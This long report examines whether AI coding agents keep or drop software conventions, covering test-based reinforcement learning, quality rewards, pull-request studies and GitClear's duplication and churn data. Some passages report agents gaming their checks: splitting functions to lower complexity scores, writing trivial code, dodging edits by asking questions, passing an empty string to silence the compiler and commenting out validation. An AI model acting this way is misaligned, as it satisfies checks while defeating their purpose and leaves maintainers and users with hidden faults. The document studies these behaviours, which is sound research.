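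### Habits copied from human code

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that agents have no reason to keep conventions unless they have to maintain the code. Developers first train a language model to predict text that includes a great deal of human code. If programmers usually check that a file exists before reading it, a model that predicts code well will usually write the check too. It can do this without having a stake in the outcome.

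In its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which sells a programming tool, describes starting with Kimi K2.5, a model whose developers had already trained it on large amounts of code. Cursor then trained the model further on data that was mostly code.

Imitation also passes on bad habits, and Zechner blames the bad designs in agents' training data for much of the complexity that agents produce. Imitation probably works best for conventions that look alike everywhere. Thousands of programs check for an empty field, so a model has seen the pattern many times. But imitation can't supply a reason specific to one program, such as the reason for the two-second wait for the bank's server.

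### Rewards for passing tests

After training a coding model to imitate examples, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. They typically give the model a repository from before someone fixed a problem, along with a description of the problem, and have it attempt a fix several times. A program runs hidden tests on each attempt and scores it 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails. The program then adjusts the model to make attempts like those that scored above the group's average more likely.

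*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this all-or-nothing score a standard recipe for training software engineering agents. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSWE, an openly available agent, used verified task completion as its only reward.

Some of the hidden tests fail before the repair and should pass after it. Most of the others are regression tests, which already pass and have to keep passing. The recipe therefore penalises an agent for breaking old behaviour, but only if a test detects the damage.

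Suppose three attempts at shortening the billing function differ only in what they do with the currency check. The first keeps it, the second deletes it, and the third keeps it and adds a regression test for it. If no hidden test submits a record without a currency, all three pass and score 1, so training doesn't favor any of them. If a hidden test does submit such a record, the second attempt scores 0. In both cases the third scores the same as the first, because only the hidden tests determine the score.

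A reward for passing tests therefore depends little on implicit safety, which is less alarming than a reward for removing it. Habits learned from human code might survive this kind of training, but they could also fade as a side effect of whatever the training rewards.

Developers can't solve this just by giving more credit for old tests. If every test counted equally, an agent that changed nothing on an issue with 95 passing tests and 5 failing ones would get 95% of the marks. Xu and colleagues found that training on the raw share of passing tests soon collapsed. They suggest that the penalty for breaking something can outweigh the reward for progress, which discourages agents from making changes. Their alternative gives less weight to groups of tests that most attempts pass and more to those that many fail. A regression test therefore regains weight when some attempts start to break the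 behaviour it protects, but the method cannot give weight to a test that nobody wrote.

For Composer 2.5, a later model, Cursor also created tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working codebase. The task was to rebuild the feature, with the existing tests as the reward. If the original feature had protections that the tests did not cover, the rebuilt version could omit them without lowering the score.

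### Side effects of training on tests

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, measured some side effects directly. They trained a small model to repair programs with a single faulty line, rewarding it only when the tests passed. Over the course of training, the average number of lines it edited on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28. The share of already correct programs that it left unchanged fell from 30.8% to 20.5%.

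Every unnecessary edit is a chance to remove a protection that no test covers. But the results on new programs are less one-sided than the training figures. Zhan and colleagues tested models of three sizes, and here are the results for the two smaller ones, before and after training on the tests alone:

| | Smallest model, before | Smallest model, after | Medium model, before | Medium model, after |
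| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty programs repaired | 36.5% | 55.1% | 41.2% | 63.9% |
| Average lines edited | 15.3 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Share of edited lines that the repair needed | 35.8% | 30.0% | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| Correct programs left alone | 30.6% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 30.7% |
| Correct programs broken | 19.3% | 17.8% | 18.7% | 11.4% |

After training, both models interfered with correct programs more often but broke fewer of them, apparently because of the reward. They also edited slightly fewer lines on average, although more of those edits were unnecessary. The table covers only damage that tests can detect, so it cannot show whether the models did more damage of other kinds, the kinds that matter for implicit safety.

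Zhan and colleagues then added a reward for editing only the lines that the repair needed. The smallest model's average edit fell to 3.0 lines, its repair rate stayed about the same at 55.3%, and it left 48.0% of correct programs unchanged. This reward should help preserve existing protections, but it could discourage new ones. For example, a programmer who repairs a calculation might also add a currency check that the tests do not require. The scoring allows a few extra lines for each fault but counts any beyond that as unnecessary.

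### Rewards for quality

Developers can also reward quality more directly. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent in 2025, on real programming tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the training aimed to make the model match human style and pull request preferences, follow instructions precisely, and run tests repeatedly until they passed. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an investor's account, adds that the preferences included comprehensive tests and code that a project would merge. If the training worked as intended, the model learned from the preferences of people who have a stake in the code's future, which substitutes for the stake it lacks.

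OpenAI also gave codex-1 standing instructions to run all automatic checks in a project's instruction file after making changes, even for a simple documentation edit. This makes a convention part of the current task, but only when somebody has already turned it into a check.

Cursor scored Composer 2 on correctness, succinctness and adherence to software engineering principles, with additional rewards for coding style. It also subtracted a penalty for effort:

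penalty = [(1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1] ÷ [*k*(1 − *q*)]

Here *x* combines the amount of text the model reads and produces with the number of actions it takes, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the model loses 2 points for the first three units of effort on a task, but only about 0.3 for three more units after the first 99. Cursor wanted the model to answer easy requests quickly and think more about hard ones.

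The penalty therefore gives optional work an immediate downside for this model, at least during training, which is the assumption the argument about agents needed. An extra regression test adds to *x*, and the penalty is steepest on small tasks, where an extra test is easiest to leave out. The rewards for good engineering push the other way, so the net effect depends on the relative size of the penalty and the rewards, and on whether the scoring detects a missing test.

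Developers have tried many other measures of quality. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, includes efficiency, security and readability among the goals that researchers turn into rewards. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) combines test results with static analysis warnings, similarity to a reference solution and other measures. If the reference solution contains a currency check, the similarity score could reward a model for including one, even if no test requires it.

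Models can exploit these measures, however. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) gives the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to improve its complexity score. The same arithmetic lowered average complexity in Linux. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and found that training on a single automatic measure of quality encourages models to game it, with some learning to write trivial code. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality besides the one the technique was meant to improve, so side effects on other conventions would often have gone unnoticed.

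In the same review, however, the more capable of the thirteen current models that Kadam tested wrote more maintainable and more secure code, although not more efficient code. None of these models bears the burden of maintenance, so something else must explain the difference, possibly better imitation, rewards for quality or a general improvement in reasoning. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

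### How long does the reward wait?

Most of these rewards have a very short horizon. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues train Composer partly on real users' reactions and can release an updated model every five hours. In a comparison of versions, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often because of this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Users often have to maintain the code later and can reject an edit they expect to cause trouble, so their feedback to the model reflects some concern for maintenance. But Composer usually receives this feedback within an hour, while the Japanese order form in the billing example appeared more than a year after the rewrite. Nobody who approved the shorter function saw anything wrong with it.

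One of Cursor's mistakes shows how closely a model can adapt to what its reward leaves out. Cursor based part of Composer's reward on the edits it made, but did not penalize it for code it did not write. Composer began to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Cursor could correct this because the drop appeared in its monitoring, whereas missing protections may not appear in anything a vendor measures.

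A reward can account for future maintenance costs before they occur if experts can predict them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks for evaluating whether a project's maintainers would merge an agent's work. Maintainers wrote the scoring rules, which cover regressions, project conventions and the quality of the agent's own tests. The graders check those tests by running them on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on both the faulty and the repaired code has not detected the fault.

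In one task the agent had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and send every warning in the program through it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of some long warnings through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the file would contain only the first line of each of those messages. The maintainers' rules caught this problem immediately, and no ordinary test of the program's behaviour at the time would have. Lu and colleagues, who work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent, offer FrontierCode as a way to evaluate models. Developers could also use the same kind of scoring in training, but it is expensive because each task took its maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare.

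### Three rival claims

The strongest claim, that agents drop every convention whose benefit comes later, is hard to believe as it stands, because agents learn partly by imitation and are rewarded for quality. It would be true if agents behaved like contractors with no reputation to protect. They would then write tests or checks only when these helped to finish the current task, and would meet any requirement with as little work as possible. If a project required a test file with each change, they would supply one that tested almost nothing. The claim could still be true of a model whose developers rewarded speed heavily and measured little else.

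A more modest claim is that agents drop only the conventions that no check enforces. This fits fairly well with training on hidden tests. Agents would preserve the currency check if a test covered it and often lose it otherwise. Cantrill's position is compatible with this claim, since he warns about LLMs left "unchecked" but still wants to use them on technical debt. It would count against the claim if agents kept common conventions that nothing enforces, because human code is full of them, or if they evaded existing checks, for example by deleting a failing test.

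It is also possible that agents don't drop any convention more often than people do. Programmers forget input checks, paste code and postpone tests, and a model that learned from their work might do these things at about the same rate. This could be true even if agents' code lacked many protections. A project could also still get worse, because a team that merges twice as many changes with the same rate of omissions ends up with twice as many omissions.

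To decide between the last two claims, researchers would need to give people and agents the same tasks, with and without a check that enforces the convention, and see whether removing the check changes agents' behaviour more than people's. Testing only agents would not be enough, because people also neglect conventions that nobody enforces.

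## Which conventions do coding agents keep, and which do they drop?

Most of the evidence on agents' habits comes from GitHub pull requests, where an agent usually leaves traces such as a bot account or a co-author line. Researchers compare pull requests that have these traces with ones that don't. This comparison can't fully isolate the agent's effect, because a developer chose the task and may have steered the agent or edited its code. Several studies use AIDev, a public collection of about 930,000 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), mostly from 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so some of the results may be out of date.

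### More new tests, fewer updates to old ones

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, examined about 33,600 AIDev pull requests from fairly popular projects. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July, when it was 58% for Codex and 23% for Cursor. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found no test changes in 50.4% of the agents' pull requests that changed the code under test. People often skip tests too, and neither study's figures come with a human comparison, so they don't show whether agents neglect tests more than people do.

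*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examines 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026, of which 18,375 showed signs of an agent. Of the pull requests with an agent, 60.1% changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the others. However, the agents' pull requests came more often from projects where tests are less common, so the raw percentages may not be a fair comparison.

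Overall rates can hide a difference between people and agents when their changes are distributed differently across projects. Suppose people include tests in 80% of their changes to project A and 30% of their changes to project B, and agents include them in 90% and 40%. If 80% of people's changes but only 60% of agents' changes go to project A, and the rest go to project B, both groups include tests in 70% of their changes overall, even though agents include them more often in each project.

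When Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of the same size within a typical project, 55.0% of those with an agent changed test code, against 45.8% of those without. For changes of 50 lines, the figures were 56.4% and 43.8%.

Agents also tested differently. Compared with pull requests made without an agent, those made with one added a test in about 7 to 10 more of every 100, changed an existing test in 5 to 8 fewer, and deleted a test in 1 to 4 fewer. Deleting fewer tests may be good, since an old test may be the only one protecting some forgotten behaviour. Updating fewer is more worrying, because a test can go out of date and still pass. If a shop lowers its threshold for free delivery from 50 dollars to 40, a test with a 60-dollar order will still pass but won't check the new threshold. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three agents repaired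 failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents were responding to failures, which these tests didn't produce.

The agents' new tests looked much like people's. Among tests with at least one assertion (a line that checks a result), agents' tests averaged 2.39 assertions and people's averaged 2.36. About 6.4% of the agents' new tests contained no explicit check, compared with 10.6% of people's. A test with no check fails only if the program crashes. People more often put their checks in shared helper functions, which the count leaves out, so the real gap may be smaller.

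Milanese and colleagues also ran the tests in 95 projects. They detected no difference in how much of the changed program code agents' and people's tests ran. In pull requests that changed only tests, however, agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they touched, compared with 55.6% for people's tests. Only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups, so this result needs a larger sample.

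A common fear is that agents make failing tests pass by removing their checks. Milanese and colleagues found that agents removed every explicit check from 0.79% of the tests they modified, compared with 0.49% for people. They drew no conclusion about which group weakens tests more, because the cases were so concentrated in a few projects.

These results are evidence against the idea that agents act like contractors with no reputation to protect. But the sample includes only merged pull requests, so reviewers may have already rejected the worst work. Some developers also probably asked for the tests.

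### Errors, silent defaults and logs

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) gives a practitioner's report of how an agent can introduce a silent default. Doernenburg works on CCMenu, a Mac program that shows whether a project's automatic builds have succeeded. CCMenu could already read results from GitHub, and he asked an agent to add support for GitLab, a similar service.

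Both services let a program identify itself with a token, a long string of characters, but neither requires one for public information. CCMenu's existing code declares the token as optional, so the Swift language requires programmers to handle the case where it is missing. The agent's new functions required a token. When later code called them without one, the program wouldn't compile.

Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent, which changed the calls to pass an empty string when there was no token. The program then compiled and worked, but an empty string had become a second, unofficial way to indicate a missing token. A later programmer who checks whether these functions received a token will always find one, even if it is only an empty string. The right fix was to make the token optional by adding a question mark to the function's declaration.

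In mid-2025, the agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, satisfied the compiler's automatic check while defeating its purpose. When Doernenburg repeated the work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the code was better, though he still wouldn't call it high quality. He now uses an agent regularly.

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in Django, a framework for building websites. A file-locking function was supposed to catch only `BlockingIOError`, which occurs when something else holds the lock. The agent's version caught every `OSError`, a much broader family of operating system errors, so an unrelated fault could look like an ordinary failure to get the lock.

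Neither case shows how often this happens. The large pull-request comparisons did not count hidden errors, silent defaults or missing input checks in code written by agents or by people.

How agents handle logging is better documented. Programs write logs as they run, and maintainers read them to find out what went wrong. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) compared agents and people within the same projects and found that agents changed logging code less often than people in 58.4% of 77 repositories. This tendency is modest, since agents changed it at least as often in the rest. More strikingly, agents failed to follow 67% of the instructions they received about logging. Those agents had written requests to follow, so having no stake in later maintenance can't fully explain the failures.

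### Writing again what already exists

Copying a function is easy to detect when the copy has the same text. Agents tend to write a new function that does the same job in different words, which ordinary tools for finding duplication miss. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, therefore used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar numbers. They gave each pull request the following score:

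redundancy = highest similarity between any new function and any existing function

If a pull request adds three functions whose closest existing matches score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, its redundancy is 0.7, the highest of the three. Before scoring, the researchers excluded functions that a programmer had only moved or renamed.

The average was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people. The gap is large, but all 617 pull requests came from one project, crewAI. The scoring also favours small changes, because a pull request that adds twenty functions has more chances of a close match than one that adds two. Huang and colleagues report no adjustment for this. Similar functions also aren't always duplicates, since two functions that call the same outside service will look alike. GitClear, a company that analyses code, has tracked duplication across far more projects.

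Huang and colleagues also classified the emotions in reviewers' comments across a wider set of 3,858 pull requests, and found that reviewers were slightly more neutral or positive towards agents' work than towards people's. They suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful. That may be true, but they did not test whether reviewers had noticed the redundancy.

CCMenu had the same problem. It already had functions for building web addresses, but the agent repeated their logic in several places and often left part of it out. One missing part let developers replace the usual server address with another for testing. The next developer who tried to test the GitLab code might notice the omission, though users never would.

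### Is agents' refactoring superficial?

Two studies of Java projects seem to disagree about how agents' refactoring compares with people's. *How do Agents Refactor* (Ottenhof, Penner and colleagues, 2026) found that the five most common refactoring edits by agents all involved annotations (labels attached to pieces of code), while people's edits were more varied and more often structural. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 52.4% of agents' refactoring edits were "high-level", close to the 54.9% for people.

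| | Ottenhof and colleagues | Horikawa and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits by agents | 413 that contained any refactoring | 3,907 whose messages also announced it |
| Edits counted | 36,196 | 32,611 |
| Agents that dominate the data | Claude Code and Copilot, about 90% of edits | Codex, 89% of all commits before selection |
| Human comparison | 86 projects with no updates since January 2021 | figures from earlier research |

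The annotation result depends heavily on a few commits. Claude Code made 16,780 of the edits that Ottenhof and colleagues counted, in only 22 commits, and over 91% of those edits involved annotations. The three most common annotation edits make up 46% of all the agents' edits, but would make up only about 7% without those 22 commits. The study is therefore weak evidence about how agents usually refactor.

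The term "high-level" in the other study is also misleading. Horikawa and colleagues use it for edits that change only the outward description of a class, method or field, such as renaming a method or adding an annotation to one. Splitting part of a long method into a new one is a more substantial change, but it counts as medium-level because it also alters the code inside. The medium-level shares were 20.0% for agents and 20.7% for people. By this measure, agents and people make similar kinds of edits, and much of what both do is fairly superficial.

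Agents and humans differed more clearly in their reasons for refactoring. A language model classified the agents' commits by purpose, and only 1.1% aimed to remove duplication. The human figure was 13.7%, but it came from earlier research at Microsoft that collected its data differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Agents' lower rate is consistent with the results on reuse.

Refactoring by either agents or people did little to remove known design problems. Horikawa and colleagues found that the median change in the number of such problems after an agent's refactoring was zero. Ottenhof and colleagues found that the number rose slightly on average after people's refactoring. Only Cursor did significantly worse than people, and that result is based on seven commits.

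Agents' behavior also depends on what they are asked to do. In an experiment in *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), agents refactored the same code with and without measurements of its complexity. In Java, 57% of the edits made without the measurements were low-level, and the most common was renaming a variable. That share fell to 32% when agents had the measurements, and they eliminated far more of the overlong methods. The agents could do structural work, but often didn't unless the operator directed them to it.

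### Reasons, warnings and permissions

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, scored how closely descriptions matched the code changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people. Agents' commit messages matched slightly better than people's (0.72 against 0.68), but their summaries of whole pull requests matched slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88).

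These scores measure whether a description fits the code, not whether it records a reason. The description "add two-second wait before sending" would perfectly match the code that waits two seconds before each message to the bank's server, but it leaves out why the wait is there. These comparisons don't measure how often agents record such reasons, or whether people do it more. When Doernenburg asked an agent why it wanted to add a needless cache to CCMenu, the agent could not explain.

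None of the pull-request studies compared how often agents and people suppress a warning or type check instead of fixing its cause. Individual cases differ. In one report, an agent commented out validation code to clear a type error, while Horikawa and colleagues show an agent replacing loosely typed Java collections with precisely typed ones, which lets the compiler catch more mistakes.

None of them counted missing permission checks either. Yu and colleagues mention security checks among the rules that agents broke while passing the tests, but give no separate figure for them.

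### A project's own rules

Large projects have many design rules that no test covers. Reviewers explain them to newcomers one pull request at a time. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark from these explanations. A language model read old review discussions from six projects and extracted each design problem, the solutions reviewers preferred and when each applied. Annotators then checked which rules were relevant to each task, leaving 495 tasks and 1,787 rules.

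The tasks come from two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real programming issues that uses tests to determine whether an agent has succeeded. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each patch (proposed code change) followed each relevant rule. Two human experts checked a sample and agreed with the majority verdict 80.8% of the time.

| Model | Tasks | Passed the tests | Obeyed every applicable rule | Broke at least one | No rule applied |
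| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | harder | 18% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | harder | 30% | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | harder | 43% | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | easier | 77% | 43% | 36% | 21% |

Passing the tests was almost unrelated to obeying the rules. The association was no higher than 0.12 for any agent, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests more than twice as often as Kimi K2 but obeyed the rules only slightly more often.

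Yu and colleagues emphasise that fewer than half of each model's patches satisfied the rules, except for Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which reached 50%. But these figures count a patch as not satisfying the rules if no rule applied to it. Among patches with at least one applicable rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed every applicable rule in 57% and Gemini 3 Pro in 54%, so more than 40% of these patches from each model still broke at least one rule.

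The benchmark also has no human score, and people would certainly not get 100%. The rules exist because reviewers had to explain them to other people. One Django task involved duplicate results from a database. A developer once fixed this by adding a call to `distinct()`, which removes duplicates. The fix passed the tests and Django accepted it, but later withdrew it because it failed with PostgreSQL, a popular database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro repeated the developer's mistake by using `distinct()`, and the benchmark's tests didn't catch it either.

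Yu and colleagues also gave the agents the relevant rules and asked them to revise their patches, because agents can't follow rules they have never seen. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that broke a rule fell from 37% to 31%, so not knowing the rules was only part of the problem.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three Python projects review 296 patches by AI models and 47 patches by people. The projects had already merged the human patches, but the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

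The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on SWE-bench's tests. After the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

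Not all of this gap comes from neglected conventions. Maintainers objected to wordy code and to code that ignored the project's standards, but they also found patches that broke other code or didn't fix the issue. METR had told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. But each model had only one attempt, while people had usually revised their patches after review before the projects merged them. METR says that better prompting or feedback could probably fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so the gap may have narrowed since the study.

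### Conventions with and without automatic checks

The evidence can be sorted by whether projects usually have an automatic check for each convention:

| Convention | Usual automatic check | Agents compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding tests | sometimes, such as a required test file | more often |
| Updating old tests | only if they fail | less often |
| Matching declared types | the compiler, in many languages | not compared |
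| Heeding other warnings | static analysis, if the project requires it | not compared |
| Reporting errors, checking input and permissions | only where a test exists | not compared |
| Reusing existing functions | rarely any | apparently less often, in one project |
| Logging | rarely any | less often in 58% of projects |
| Refactoring | rarely any | similar edits, but less often to remove duplication |
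| Following design rules | few | broke a rule in 36% to 43% of patches, with no human figure |
| Recording reasons | none | not compared |

Automatic checks explain some of this pattern. Agents run tests and respond to failures, which helps explain why they leave outdated tests that still pass. They also seem to do poorly on reuse and design rules, where mistakes rarely trigger a failure. But agents add new tests more often than people do, even though many projects don't require them.

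Milanese and colleagues provide a rough test of whether agents depend on enforcement more than people do. They divided projects into thirds by how often people's pull requests changed tests. Agents' pull requests changed tests more often than people's in all three groups, by a median of 5.6 percentage points where people tested least, 13.8 in the middle third and 2.7 where people tested most. The researchers did not record which projects enforced testing, and agents have less room to lead where nearly everyone tests. Still, if agents needed enforcement more than people do, they should have fallen behind in the projects where people tested least, but they were ahead there.

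Another explanation fits the results somewhat better. Agents do well when a convention means adding something familiar next to the new code, as writing a test usually does, but worse when it requires knowing what the project already contains, such as an old test, a function that does the same job or a decision from a past review. Imitating human code would produce this pattern. However, some of these comparisons rest on very little data, and hardly any cover the conventions that protect users most directly, such as input and permission checks.

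Without an automatic check, a project depends on its reviewers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared reviews of agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories. Where a review was recorded, a person took part in 42% of the reviews of agents' work and 47% of those of people's work. AI agents did the rest alone, although maintainers may have read some of the code without commenting.

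## Have code duplication and churn risen with AI coding tools?

If agents keep writing functions that a project already has, codebases should gradually fill with near-copies. GitClear, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, has published several reports since January 2024 that look for this in the change histories of companies and open-source projects. People often cite them for the claim that AI makes code more repetitive and shorter-lived. The reports cover all kinds of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents.

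### What a history of changes can show

Version history stores each commit as a list of removed and added lines. Analysts use these lists to identify churn, moved lines and duplicated blocks.

Churn is the share of newly written code that somebody changes or deletes soon afterwards. GitClear sets the limit at two weeks, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Copilot Research Finds 'Downward Pressure on Code Quality'* (2024). If a programmer adds 100 lines and the team rewrites four of them and deletes two within that time, churn is 6%. This measure doesn't distinguish fixing a mistake from improving code after a colleague's review, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody notices until after the two weeks.

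A line counts as moved when a programmer cuts it from one place and pastes it into another. Suppose the shop with the free-delivery rule calculates its delivery charge in ten lines of the website's checkout file. If a programmer moves them to a shared file so that the phone app can use them too, they count as ten moved lines. If the programmer copies them there instead, the ten new lines count as copy/pasted. GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring and reuse, because tidying code often means moving it. But if an agent rewords the lines while moving them, none match, and the same tidying counts as ten deletions and ten additions.

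GitClear's latest study counts a block as duplicated when five or more meaningful lines in a row appear more than once. This count is a poor guide to the risk that somebody corrects one copy and misses another, a problem for which *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) cites research from 2009. Suppose each of the shop's five copies of its delivery rule is six lines long, and somebody corrects the third line in every copy except the one in the refund calculator. That copy now matches the others for only two lines before the correction and three after it, so it no longer counts as a duplicate, and the count falls just as the difference between the copies starts to cause harm.

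### GitClear's reports from 2024 to 2026

Harding (2024), GitClear's chief executive, began the series with an analysis of 153 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2023. *AI Code Churn* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that churn rose from 3.3% to 5.5% over those years and that GitClear forecast 7.1% for 2024.

The next report, GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), covered 211 million lines from 2020 to 2024. It reported "4x more code cloning" and said that copy/pasted lines had outnumbered moved lines for the first time. The shares of changed lines shifted less than that headline figure, with copy/pasted lines rising from 8% to 18% and moved lines falling from 25% to under 10%, according to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*.

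GitClear's slides for a later talk, LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI*, give the fullest breakdown:

| Type of changed line | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added | 40.9% | 44.3% |
| Deleted | 19.9% | 21.5% |
| Updated | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Moved | 20.6% | 6.9% |
| Copy/pasted | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| Found and replaced | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Churn (a separate measure) | 3.3% | 5.1% |

Churn in 2025 was well below the 7.1% that GitClear had forecast for 2024, and below the 5.5% it had reported for 2023. The samples differ, so churn may not have fallen, but the predicted doubling did not happen.

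In 2026 GitClear worked with GitKraken, a maker of tools for version control, on a study of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports these results:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Duplicated blocks | up 81% |
| Moved lines | down 70% |
| Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year | down 74% |
| Calls to other functions in new commits | down 35% |
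| Constructs that suppress errors | up 47% |

Harding told LeadDev, "It's encouraging that the duplication didn't increase as much and churn only somewhat." The earlier slides already showed an 80% rise in duplication, which fits his remark, although the two figures may start from different years. He was more worried about the neglect of old code, and said he was surprised by how broad the pattern was.

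The last row is the most relevant to safety conventions, since none of the large pull-request comparisons counted hidden errors. GitClear counts constructs such as catch blocks, which run when an error occurs and can let the program carry on, and operators that quietly return an empty value when something is missing. In the billing function, a catch block could assume dollars whenever the currency is missing, or it could log the problem and stop the payment, as a careful programmer would want. It is hard to tell these apart by counting. Harding says maintainers will also struggle to work out which error handling somebody added for a reason. The 47% is a reason to suspect that programs are hiding more errors, but some of the new blocks may be appropriate.

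### Heavy users of AI and non-users

Most of GitClear's reports compare one year with another, so they can't tell who used AI. Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, took a more direct approach. GitClear obtained usage records from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and compared developers at commercial firms over 2,172 developer-weeks in late 2025. The averages per week were:

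| | Non-users | Regular users | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting code change (GitClear's own score) | 221 | 938 | 4.2 |
| Lasting change to test code (same score) | 37 | 147 | 4.0 |
| Minutes of colleagues' review time | 133 | 416 | 3.1 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 9.4 |

The churn ratio comes from unrounded figures. Even heavier users, the "power users", scored 3,084 for lasting change and churned 173 lines a week, but there were few of them.

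Regular users also copy/pasted 4.1 times as many lines as non-users, but they produced 4.2 times as much lasting code. Relative to output, they copied code and wrote tests at about the same rate as non-users, and only their churn was much higher. The similar copying rates weaken the case that AI tools drive duplication. Harding attributes them to the heaviest users being senior engineers who notice copies and remove them. He predicted that duplication would become highest among moderate users as less experienced developers took up AI during 2026.

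Harding does not believe that AI quadruples anyone's output. Senior engineers, who produce more anyway, tend to adopt new tools early. So do start-ups, whose median developer produces 89% more lasting code than the median developer at a large company. People may also use AI more in their most energetic weeks. When GitClear compared regular users with their own work a year earlier, output had risen by only about 25%. GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect* adds that the researchers inferred seniority from behaviour, without job titles to check it against.

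The same objections apply to the ninefold gap in churn, because it also compares different people. A start-up that is still deciding what to sell will rewrite a lot of last week's code, whoever wrote it. Harding himself lists changing requirements and similar causes of churn, and says churn is far from a pure sign of bad code.

GitClear and GitKraken both sell measurement tools, so they have a commercial interest in the results. Harding's report includes an offer to produce the same figures for readers' own teams. In notes on its earlier study, GitClear (2025) listed "The year that copy/paste won" as one possible way to frame the results. But that interest doesn't favor only one conclusion, because managers who fear AI and managers who love it both have reason to buy measurements, and GitClear did publish the comparison that was more favorable to AI. A bigger difficulty is that much of the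 data comes from private codebases, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

### Code that programmers labelled as AI-written

An independent study of public code found the opposite on duplication. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments such as "by ChatGPT", using 66 phrases that covered eleven AI tools. They then used a set of rules and a language model to remove comments about other uses of AI, such as a program that sends requests to ChatGPT. That left 19,816 files.

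They then worked out which part of each file the comment described. A comment just above a function normally refers to that function, while one at the top of a file usually covers the whole file. In samples checked by hand, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files did have a comment calling them AI-written. For each function or file, they looked for human-written code of similar length in the same project and language, from before the project's first known use of AI.

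Mao and colleagues found that 27.57% of lines were duplicated in the human-written code, compared with 14.29% in the AI-written code. Nearly all of the difference came from duplication across files. They had usually picked two human samples for each AI sample, which could have inflated the human figure, but the human code still had more duplication across files when they used only one human sample for each AI sample.

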